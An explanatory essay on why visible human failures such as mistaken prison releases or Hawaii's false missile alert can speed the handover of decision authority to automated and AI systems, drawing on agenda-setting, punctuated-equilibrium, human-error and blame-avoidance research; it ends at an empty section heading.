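# How visible human failures speed the transfer of authority to AI systems

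## What it means to hand authority to a machine after a human failure

Governments and organisations sometimes respond to a disaster or scandal by giving a machine power over a decision that a person got wrong. The machine may be a simple automatic brake or a system that uses artificial intelligence (AI). The claim that visible human failures speed up such transfers means that the machine gets its power earlier than it would have without the public failure, not just that automation spreads.

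Take an invented case. A clerk in a prison office confuses two men with the same surname and frees the one who has two years left to serve. Newspapers run the story for a week and a minister apologises. A contractor has been offering the prison service a checking program for years, and within three months the service installs it. The program compares every release with the court's records and can refuse to open the gate. The clerk still signs the form, but when the program finds a mismatch the signature no longer frees anyone. (The mistaken releases from English prisons in 2025 are the nearest real case.)

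The program in this story has delegated authority, meaning the power to settle or constrain a decision that a person used to make. Automation is a broader term. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines it as a device or system that independently carries out a function a human used to perform. That definition includes a printer that fills in release forms, even though the printer has no effect on which prisoners are released.

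### Levels and scope of authority

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank created a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined it in 2000. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from these two works through the levels of driving automation to recent scales for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

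In the 2000 version, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 4 it suggests a single option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level of automation can differ between functions. A program might collect court records and calculate release dates with no human help, then leave the choice entirely to the clerk.

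A scale of five authority levels suits this subject better than the ten-level scale. Few news reports or statutes give enough detail to tell ten levels apart. The ten-level scale also has no separate step for a machine that stops a person who is already acting, which is what the prison program does.

| Authority level | Everyday example | In the prison office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine informs | A fuel gauge shows a nearly empty tank | A screen shows the clerk the latest court order |
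| 2. It recommends | A satnav suggests a route | The program advises "hold" and the clerk chooses |
| 3. It acts unless stopped | A phone senses a hard fall and calls for help unless its owner cancels | The program cancels a doubtful release at noon unless the clerk objects |
| 4. It overrides a person | Anti-lock brakes ease off while the driver is still pressing the pedal | The program refuses a release that the clerk has approved |
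| 5. It decides with no person placed to intervene | A mail server deletes junk mail before anyone sees it | The program frees and holds prisoners, and no clerk reviews the list |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its makers design it to operate without user involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from capability. Its five levels are based on the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only monitor. A very capable agent stays low on the scale if it has to consult its user before each action. Because people choose the level, they can raise it in a week after a scandal, even if the software has not improved.

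The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to single scales of this kind. He separates the level of automation from the level of human control, and argues that designers should seek a high level of both. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure is highly automated, but the photographer still decides what to shoot and when. His objection works well against scales that measure how much work the machine does. Most of it doesn't apply to the five authority levels, because they measure only who makes the final decision.

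The levels leave out scope, the set of decisions that the machine's authority covers. The prison program is at level 4, but only for blocking releases. It cannot free anyone, shorten a sentence or move a prisoner to another jail. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy but can do very little with it. Scope can also grow while the level stays the same, for instance when the prison service extends the program from releases to transfers and then to home leave.

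### Formal and working authority

A machine's formal authority is what a law, rule or contract permits it to do, which often differs from its working authority, or what it actually decides in daily practice. The distinction comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) dealt with human bosses and subordinates, and separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which it called "real authority".

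In their model a superior may always overrule a subordinate's proposal. She learns enough to judge for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns enough to propose something with probability *e*. Her best option is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite option is worth a fraction α of that on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

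*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The first term covers the cases she judges herself, and the second covers those where she knows too little and approves whatever the subordinate suggests. As long as α is above zero, approving makes sense, because an uninformed choice of her own would probably turn out worse. So the subordinate in effect decides a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases without having the right to.

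Aghion and Tirole's theory can be applied to a clerk, as the superior, and a program that recommends decisions, as the subordinate. If the clerk has time to look properly at one file in ten, and the program produces an answer for 95 files in a hundred, the program decides 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the cases, though it is still formally at level 2. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift control to subordinates in this way, and a prison office on a busy morning has both. The part of their theory about information applies to software, but the part about a subordinate's private motives for making an effort does not obviously apply.

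Something close to this happened in programming. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests, because most of the commands may have been harmless, and careful readers would have approved those too. In August 2026, the company replaced user approval with an automated check as the default on several subscription plans. If many users were clicking without reading, working authority had already moved to the machine, and formal authority followed. Anthropic did not cite any user's disastrous mistake as the reason for the change, so authority can move up the scale without a scandal, and any claim about the effect of scandals has to allow for that.

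Courts have also had to deal with the gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans, and banks make the lending decisions. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score itself counts as an automated decision to the extent that banks give it a determining role. EU data protection law prohibits such decisions in principle. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) recounts. In the terms used above, SCHUFA's formal role was at level 1 or 2, but the judges looked at its working authority.

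A machine can also have more formal standing than working authority. In 2025 the Albanian government gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI avatar that had begun that January as a chatbot, but Diella appears to have had no working authority over tenders. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", the German broadcaster DW reported, but the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) quotes Rama as saying that Diella will "eventually" help to evaluate tenders. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj gave the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into public procurement, according to a statement from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike,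 ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

### What counts as a salient human failure

A salient human failure is a harmful, widely noticed event that officials, journalists and the public blame on a person's error, negligence or misconduct. They may be wrong about the cause, and some cases do not fit the definition neatly. Political scientists use the broader term "focusing event" for sudden harms that attract wide attention, whatever their cause.

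One kind of human failure is an operator's mistake in a badly designed system. On 13 January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The employee who sent the alert had misunderstood a drill and believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, and the agency had not required a second officer to confirm an alert. The drill announcement had included the words "This is not a drill", according to MPR News (2018). The governor's statement that day that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", reported in Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018), was incorrect. The *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* from the FCC, the US communications regulator, blamed human error and inadequate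 safeguards. Hawaii's own inquiry listed "poor computer software design" among the causes, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

Hawaii's false alert still counts as a salient human failure, because for the first weeks the public story was about an employee who pressed a button. It makes sense to classify an event by the explanation that prevails when decision-makers choose their response, since an inquiry that later spreads the blame cannot change what they believed at the time.

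Chronic understaffing does not by itself count as a visible human failure, because it has no specific date and usually no single culprit. A fatal mistake by an exhausted nurse counts if the coverage is about the nurse rather than the hospital's budget. Understaffing can still shift authority in the less visible way that Aghion and Tirole describe, since overloaded people approve what they have no time to check.

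An exposed bribe counts as a visible human failure because corruption is misconduct. A general reputation for crooked tenders does not, so Albania is a borderline case at best, because Rama offered Diella as a remedy for corruption across procurement. Diella's first year also showed that a machine meant to replace people still depends on them. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, IntelliNews reported. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still unresolved at Diella's first anniversary in September 2026.

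The hardest cases to classify are those in which a person wrongly trusted a machine. Suppose a pharmacist hands out a lethal dose because the software recommended it. The event meets the definition if the public blames the pharmacist for not checking. If the public blames the software instead, the event is a machine failure and probably pushes authority back toward people. Often the public blames both. A count of cases should list these events separately from ordinary human errors, because they may push authority toward people rather than machines.

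### The claim in five premises

With these terms the claim becomes a chain, and each link can break separately.

1. The failure draws attention. Evidence against this would be press coverage, hearings and official inquiries that stay at their usual level after the event.
2. People blame a person. This premise fails where the prevailing explanation is faulty equipment, bad software or a thin budget. A machine may still follow, but then blame did not bring it.
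3. A machine is ready, and somebody proposes it. A failure that finds no working product on the market counts against the premise, and so does one where the product exists and nobody with influence takes it up.
4. Authority moves to the machine sooner than it would have. This is the difficult one to test, since nobody can observe the date on which the same organisation would have acted without the failure. It looks doubtful if the organisation had already fixed a date and merely kept to it, or if similar organisations that suffered no failure made the same change at the same time. It is false if neither level nor scope changed and the machine received only a title.
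5. The transfer lasts. Formal repeal would count against it. So would a quieter reversal in which the rule stays on the books while staff switch the machine off or ignore it.

The full claim requires all five premises to hold, so its probability for any given failure is the product of five conditional probabilities. If, for illustration, each premise held 70% of the time given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold in about one case in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Every step can therefore be likely while the complete sequence remains uncommon, so a few vivid examples are weak evidence of how often failures lead to handovers to machines. A fair test has to include the failures that no such handover followed.

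### Other responses to the same failure

Hawaii seems to have responded to its false missile alert without giving a machine any authority. The state agency required two qualified officers to validate every alert and test, gave supervisors advance notice of drills, and wrote a template for correcting false alarms, MPR News reported. It also stopped running the missile drills.

The prison service in the invented case had a similar range of choices. It could have punished the clerk, which is quick, cheap and visible, or retrained the whole office. It could have hired more staff so that each file got a proper reading, though that costs money every year. It could also have required a second signature, or given the clerks better information, such as a photograph beside each name. These responses compete with the machine for money and political attention, but an organisation can combine them with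 it, and one under pressure may well announce several on the same day.

Giving people better information is the hardest of these responses to tell apart from a transfer of authority, because a machine often supplies the information, and a machine that informs is already on the first authority level. When a screen shows a photograph, the clerk still has to compare two faces. A red or green light beside the name also, formally, only informs the clerk. But if clerks stop opening the files and follow the light, they have handed working authority to the machine, even though the rules haven't changed.

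## How a sudden disaster opens the way to new policy

In the invented prison case, a contractor had offered its checking program for years before a mistaken release led the service to install it. The political scientist John Kingdon explained such delays in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy.

### Kingdon's three streams

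Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently of one another. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from feedback on existing programmes, and sometimes from a disaster. The policy stream holds solutions, which specialists develop and promote whether or not anybody wants them yet. The politics stream consists of party control of government, interest groups' preferences and the national mood, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes as elected officials' perception of what the public wants.

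A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Somebody still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are advocates who attach a solution they already favour to whatever problem has just become urgent. In the prison, a week of newspaper stories made the problem urgent and gave the minister a reason to act. The stories didn't improve the contractor's program, and the contractor could only benefit from them if it had already built one.

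After the September 11 attacks, lawmakers had a solution ready before they had a full account of the problem. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, but the commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004. Many of the Act's provisions, if not most, had been on the American right's wish list for years, according to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019).

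Kingdon thought that a disaster rarely changes the policy agenda by itself and needs an "accompaniment", such as an existing worry or a second disaster. He interviewed transport specialists over several years, and they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979. Two airliners had crashed within months of each other, one in a collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the other in Chicago in 1979. People are more likely to see a trend, rather than a fluke, when a second crash follows soon after the first.

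### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. It could mean a disaster, a policymaker's personal experience, or a symbol that catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for rising medical costs. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, kept only the first meaning. The definition in Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, has several criteria:

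- The event is sudden. An earthquake qualifies and a rising sea level does not. Officials can also claim that nobody could have foreseen a sudden event, which moves the blame from people to chance.
- It is relatively rare. Birkland later suggested that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible. Hawaii's false missile alert meets this criterion even though there was no missile.
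- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or on a community of interest, such as airline passengers. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place at one time, so aviation produces more focusing events than the roads do.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it almost simultaneously. Officials and companies therefore get no head start in which to prepare their explanation.

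A visible human failure need not meet all of these criteria. A bribery scandal does not meet the last one if ministers knew about the bribe for a year before a newspaper exposed it, though someone may still lose their job over it.

Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because an event can meet every criterion and still change nothing. Observers can measure an event's focal power, or how much attention it brings to an issue, only afterward, and Birkland allowed two years for the effects to appear. The word "potential" also prevents a circular argument. If focusing events were defined as the disasters that moved Congress, the claim that focusing events move Congress would be trivially true.

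### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

Birkland studied four kinds of disaster in the United States. He measured how much the agenda grew after each event and compared it with deaths, property damage and the number of people such an event might affect. His model also included news coverage, the groups that spoke up in Congress, and the tone of their remarks about existing policy. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, heavier news coverage and greater damage went with more attention to the problem, but the internal politics of each field strongly affected what happened next.

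Earthquakes have repeatedly led to new laws, and Birkland's lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), list decades of examples. After the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, California passed the Field Act, which required stronger school buildings. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led within four years to state laws on fault zones, hospital safety and a seismic safety commission. Even the Mexico City earthquake of 1985 led to new laws in California the following year. Hurricanes had much less effect. Birkland found only one, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the big earthquakes had. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create a similar one for wind damage until 2004.

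He gives four reasons for the difference. Engineers and seismologists formed a large professional community that pressed for a national programme, and hurricanes had no community of similar size. Earthquakes inspire more dread because they come without warning, while forecasts give people time to prepare for a hurricane or evacuate. Large earthquakes also struck the same region repeatedly, while hurricane damage was scattered. Hurricane protection relies more on restricting where people may build, which voters generally dislike, than earthquake protection does, which relies on engineering.

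Testimony to Congress fits the point about professionals. When witnesses discussed earthquakes without referring to a specific event, they talked mainly about the national programme for reducing damage. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a specific storm. So the earthquake specialists had something to propose at the next opportunity for new policy. This is an example of readiness, meaning how far people have built, tested and promoted a solution before a failure occurs. Readiness is probably the most useful of Birkland's explanations for studying the transfer of authority to machines, but the two hazards differ in at least five ways, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

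In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and television viewers across the country saw pictures of oiled birds in a wilderness. The spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleanup rules, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. After the spill, environmental groups testified more often and mentioned particular spills by name. Oil companies' representatives testified less often and preferred to discuss oil spills in general. One of the competing explanations for the accident was that the captain was drunk, so the spill was at least partly a visible human failure.

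The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had weaker effects, although it is the best-known nuclear accident in the United States. Part of the reactor's fuel melted, but the accident did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. Industry representatives were happy to testify about it because they could present it as proof that their layers of safety equipment had worked. Opinion on nuclear power had also already polarised. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones concluded that the closed circle of officials that had run nuclear policy collapsed by 1974, so the accident cannot have caused this collapse, the main change people often credit to it.

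### Why attention often produces no law

School shootings attract enormous attention in the United States but seldom change policy much. After the Columbine shooting of 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and poorly funded prevention programmes. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found a similar range of explanations in the news and in Congress, but the laws Congress passed addressed only a few of them, through harsher penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention. Congress doesn't run schools, the First Amendment limits what it can do about entertainment, and the gun lobby blocked gun restrictions.

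Opponents of change can also fill the debate with their own account of the problem, or wait until people notice what the proposed solutions would cost. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest fades in an "issue-attention cycle", in which alarm gives way to awareness of the costs and then to boredom. DeLeo and colleagues add that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that experience from several events usually has to accumulate first. Even a new law may only put more money into existing arrangements. For example, a government might respond to a prisoner's mistaken release by hiring twenty more clerks without reconsidering how the prison makes decisions.

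### Slow crises and tired audiences

Birkland's definition suits earthquakes better than epidemics, as COVID-19 showed. DeLeo and colleagues checked the pandemic against his criteria. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, it affected the whole world, and US officials knew of it before most of the public did. The pandemic still took over the agenda. Across 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times rose far more with COVID-19 than with earlier outbreaks.

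Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the third quarter of 2020. Nearly all funded relief, testing or care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues therefore propose classifying crises by how fast signs of the crisis accumulate and how long its effects last. SARS in 2003 was fast and short, like a typical focusing event. Avian flu was slow and long, which gave officials time to prepare. COVID-19 was fast and long, and such a crisis can open several windows for new policy in succession. A run of mistaken releases over many months could also open several windows in a prison service, even if no single release was serious enough to open one.

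Public attention may also have become harder to win. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) used Google searches to compare public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic. Interest fell significantly during the pandemic and had not recovered afterwards. The proposed cause is numbness from a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation, which makes disaster stories less able to hold people's attention. Six storms per period is a small sample, though, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in how many people they hit. Searches also measure public curiosity rather than legislators' behaviour. If the decline is real, a human error in 2026 needs to be more shocking than one in 1990 to get the same response.

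### Why policy moves in jumps

Baumgartner and Jones began with policy changes, whereas Birkland began with disasters and looked for changes in policy. In a 1993 book, they asked why most policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. A punctuation is a large, sudden policy change after a long period of small ones.

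Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, attributes the quiet periods to policy monopolies. A small group of officials and interest groups agrees on what the problem is and presents it as technical or already solved, so that outsiders stay away. A government can handle thousands of issues at once this way because specialists deal with each one, but its leaders can consider only a few. When an issue reaches them, outsiders offer new definitions of the problem, courts or committees that had ignored it claim a role in deciding it, and each new participant attracts more.

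*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) sets out the underlying theory of decisions. An ideal official would follow many indicators, weight each by its relevance and reliability, and adjust policy in proportion to the total. Real officials have limited attention, so they fix on one or two indicators and neglect the others. For example, policymakers had plenty of information before 2004 about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but gave it little weight until photographs of abused prisoners came out.

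Institutions then add friction. Legislative procedure, bargaining and vetoes stop most weak demands for change, but the unsolved part of the problem remains and grows. Suppose that pressure to fix a prison's release system rises by one unit a year, and the service acts only when the total exceeds 3.5. Instead of making a one-unit change every year, as it would without friction, the service does nothing for three years and makes a four-unit change in the fourth. If a scandal adds two units in the second year, the total reaches four and the same change comes two years early. Pressure can also fall, both in the model and in practice, when an opposing signal cancels what has built up. A scandal that comes before such a fall may produce a change that would otherwise never have happened.

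### Budget changes and their fat tails

Public budgets provide long records that researchers can search for punctuations. *Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) plots almost 4,000 yearly changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. Most fall between a cut of 5% and a rise of 15%, so the graph has a tall, narrow centre. It also has long, "fat" tails of very large changes on both sides, and Baumgartner grouped every rise above 150% into one bar to keep the graph readable. The yearly totals of the federal budget since 1791 have a similar shape.

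Researchers have found the pattern elsewhere, including in British and German national budgets and Texas school districts. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) extended the comparison to many Western democracies. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

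Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from extreme values. For yearly changes *x* with average μ, it is

*K* = average of (*x* − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (*x* − μ)²]².

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each deviation, so a deviation five times as big counts 625 times as much. A normal distribution, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. A distribution with a tall centre and fat tails has a higher value.

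A hypothetical budget grows at exactly its average rate in 96 years out of 100. In two of the remaining years it grows by 50 percentage points more than that, and in the other two by 50 points less. The average squared deviation is 4 × 2,500 ÷ 100 = 100, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 10 points. The average fourth power is 4 × 6,250,000 ÷ 100 = 250,000, and dividing by 100² gives a kurtosis of 25. An analyst who knew only the average and the standard deviation, and assumed a bell curve, would expect a deviation of 50 points or more about once in 1.7 million years, but this budget had four in a century.

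Kurtosis can rise when jumps become less frequent, so a higher value does not mean that there are more of them. In the same example, removing two of the four jumps, one up and one down, doubles the kurtosis to 50, because the remaining jumps stand out more. In *Why We Should Use the GINI Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kaplaner and Steinebach (2022) instead recommend that coefficient, which is best known from studies of income inequality.

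Jones and Baumgartner used simulations to test whether limited attention and friction could produce such distributions. They added up five random indicators, none of which followed a bell curve. When the indicators had equal weights, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost exactly that of a normal distribution. When one indicator had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. To imitate a system that ignores weak signals and overreacts to strong ones, they cubed a set of normally distributed signals, and kurtosis rose to 36. They also simulated friction by letting unanswered pressure accumulate over a million time periods. The output resembled real budgets but had thinner tails, probably because the simulation did not include bandwagon effects.

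They conclude that variation in world events cannot by itself explain the fat tails, because the sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve even when the separate influences don't follow one. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* disputes this argument's assumption that the inputs vary equally widely in every period. Public opinion data suggest that they don't. If half of all years are calm, with a standard deviation of 1, and half are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 3, the mixture has a kurtosis of 4.9 even though each half is normally distributed. Some of the fat tail may therefore come from the mix of calm and turbulent periods.

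The budget data are much better evidence that policy moves in jumps than that disasters cause the jumps. Cairney warns against equating a jump with a single event, since an event may only start a process that runs for years. Spending is also a poor guide to authority, because a prison service can let a program block releases, where before it only advised on them, without changing what it pays the contractor.

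### Prediction or hindsight

Birkland calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events after they happen but cannot predict how focal one will be. He also concedes that researchers tend to study fields prone to disaster, and so may be choosing cases where they already expect an effect. Kingdon's theory of policy windows has the same weakness if the only evidence that a window was open is that a law passed.

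The standard examples of focusing events all drew attention, but none of them fits the simple story in which a disaster reveals a problem and the government then fixes it. A 2016 review of research on Kingdon's streams named the September 11 attacks, Three Mile Island and Columbine as focusing events that "recognizably preceded policy change". Birkland examined all three and found that the attacks helped to pass measures people had wanted for years, that the nuclear accident came after the old nuclear policy had collapsed, and that Columbine led to modest laws that had little to do with most of the causes under discussion.

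Birkland still thinks that someone who knows the event and the people working on the issue can make some predictions. Explanations and pet solutions should multiply in the first days, most of the solutions should fail, and the range under discussion should narrow over time. These predictions are testable, but they don't identify which solution will win. Predictions about whole policy fields are more promising. By the mid-1980s, an observer could reasonably have expected the next destructive earthquake in California to lead to new safety laws, and the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 did.

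In a fair test, researchers would list every disaster or scandal that met Birkland's criteria on the day it happened, record its size and the solutions available, and estimate the chance of a new law or rule within two years. Two years later, they would compare these forecasts with what happened. They would need to record how ready each solution was at the start, because once an organisation has installed a machine, people are likely to remember it as having been ready all along.

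## Why blaming a person can lead to a machine

When a prison releases someone by mistake, whether the prison service installs a machine in response depends largely on how people interpret the mistake. If they see one careless clerk, the obvious remedy is to dismiss that clerk. A machine becomes attractive once they conclude that clerks in general are too unreliable for the task.

### Causal stories

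People in politics compete to establish what caused a problem, because the accepted cause affects who has to pay and who gets to fix it. The political scientist Deborah Stone made this argument in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). She sorted the competing accounts into four kinds, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives examples of each. Accidental harm comes from luck or nature, as with a hurricane. Intentional harm comes from people who knew what they were doing, like the cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the danger. Inadvertent harm is the unintended result of something people chose to do, and Stone includes carelessness and neglect here. Mechanical harm comes from things with no will of their own that people designed or programmed, or from officials who apply a rule to the letter.

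Each story makes a different remedy look sensible in the prison:

| Causal story | How people explain the mistaken release | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Two prisoners happened to share a surname | Compensation, or no change |
| Intent | The clerk took a bribe | Prosecution, or a machine that removes the clerk's discretion |
| Neglect | The clerk did not read the file | Discipline, retraining, or a machine that checks the clerk |
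| Mechanical cause | The software showed the wrong record | Repairing the software, or giving clerks more say |

Blaming a failure on neglect makes the strongest case for giving the task to a machine, but it also makes a case for disciplining and retraining people. People can also explain the same event in more than one way. The textbook lists Hawaii's false missile alert under mechanical causes because officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system, although a person had sent the alert.

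People are biased in how they weigh these stories. The psychologist Alicke found in experiments that they tend to see the most blameworthy act as the main cause of a harm. He also draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's "handle" criterion, which holds that people pick out as the cause something they could do something about. A contractor with a finished checking program gives the minister a way to act on the clerk's inattention. The program's availability may therefore make that inattention look like the cause, so the second and third premises of the claim are probably not independent.

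### The bad operator and the bad system

Safety researchers have long argued over whether to treat an error as a cause or a symptom. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasts a person approach with a system approach. Managers who take the person approach blame accidents on forgetfulness or carelessness, and respond with posters, extra procedures, retraining and discipline. Those who take the system approach expect people to err and ask why the defences failed. Reason compares the defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from an operator's mistake, and others from decisions that designers and managers made years earlier, such as leaving an office short of staff.

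The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the person approach the "bad apple theory". It holds that the system is basically safe and only needs protection from unreliable people, so replacing them is a logical step. *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (Dekker, 2017) lists technology that monitors or replaces people as a standard recommendation under this theory, alongside tighter procedures and punishment.

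The crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people, shows how much the two accounts can differ. A contractor's mechanics had loaded oxygen generators into the hold without safety caps, and the generators caught fire. Prosecutors charged employees of the contractor. But Dekker points out in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* that the work card told the mechanics to fit caps when there were none in Miami. Software that blocked the sign-off might have kept the generators off the aircraft, but somebody would still have had to supply the caps.

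A machine can therefore make sense under the system account too, and Reason counts alarms and automatic shutdowns among the defences. The two accounts differ in what else changes when the machine is added. Suppose the clerk misses one wrong release in 50 and the program misses one in 20. If their misses are independent, together they miss one in 1,000. If the clerk stops reading files and leaves the checking to the program, the office misses one in 20, which is worse than the clerk alone. Dekker argues that technology moves human error or changes its form. He describes a jet whose warning light had been on for months. Its pilots treated the light as a false alarm before violent oscillations killed seven passengers.

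### Blame avoidance

Managers have reasons to blame the operator even when that explanation is wrong. Reason notes that separating an individual's mistake from the institution protects managers and, in Britain, is legally convenient. Dekker adds that it is cheap and saves face. These motives alone explain why organisations blame the clerk, but not why they would bring in a machine, since dismissing the clerk costs less.

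Repeated failures may help explain why blaming a person can lead to a machine. In *Blame Games*, Resodihardjo (2023) surveys the research and reports an argument by Annika Brändström and Sanneke Kuipers that blame falls on the operational level when an event looks like a one-off, but rises to ministers when it seems to reveal a wider problem. After a third clerk frees the wrong prisoner, the minister needs a remedy that covers every clerk, such as a machine or a larger staff.

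In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Passing the buck is one of the strategies he lists. In the same decade, Morris Fiorina argued that legislators delegate unpopular choices to agencies partly so that voters blame the agencies for the costs.

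A simple version of the trade-off helps here. Suppose a minister who keeps a decision expects credit *b* and blame *c*. If she delegates it, she keeps a share *p* of the credit and a share *q* of the blame. Delegation pays when

(1 − *q*)*c* > (1 − *p*)*b*,

or in words, when she sheds more blame than she gives up in credit. Nobody congratulates a minister on a correct release, so *b* is close to zero in a prison service. Almost any fall in blame would then make a machine worth having.

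Politicians already use rules to avoid blame. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) describes "government by autopilot", in which a formula written in advance cuts pensions or raises taxes once a trigger is reached. The politicians who wrote it keep "clean hands" because the cuts or tax increases come later. Politicians can still override the formula, as they did in Sweden and Germany when they softened automatic pension cuts before elections.

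According to Resodihardjo, the political scientist Christopher Hood distinguishes two ways politicians can prepare for blame before a crisis: they can create a separate body to blame, or a standard procedure to cite as an excuse. A program from an outside contractor lets them do both, because they can blame the contractor and cite the program as the standard procedure.

The public may not accept the excuse. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy gave more than 2,700 Americans a story in which a judge put a repeat drunk driver on probation and the driver then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had given advice. Respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm more than one who had decided alone, by 9% of the scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. A judge who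 had rejected the algorithm's advice got 6% more blame. These differences were small, and a third sample showed no significant ones.

In the inequality, *q* was about 1 or a little higher, so delegation gave no protection. Some respondents seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the duty to judge independently. The experiment is less informative about a minister who buys a system that blocks releases by itself, because no official decides each case. But buying the system is also a decision, and after a failure reporters can find out who signed for it.

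Officials may still believe that an algorithm will shield them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite work by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect the recommendation to absorb part of the blame. But in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, a case study of American criminal justice, Hartmann and Wenzelburger found that officials valued risk scores mainly because a statistical prediction replaced deep uncertainty. Shifting blame seemed much less important. Deflecting blame can also lose support. In survey experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it. Blame avoidance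 is therefore a plausible motive for buying a machine, but the evidence for it is mixed, and the purchase seems unlikely to protect the buyer.

### The moral crumple zone

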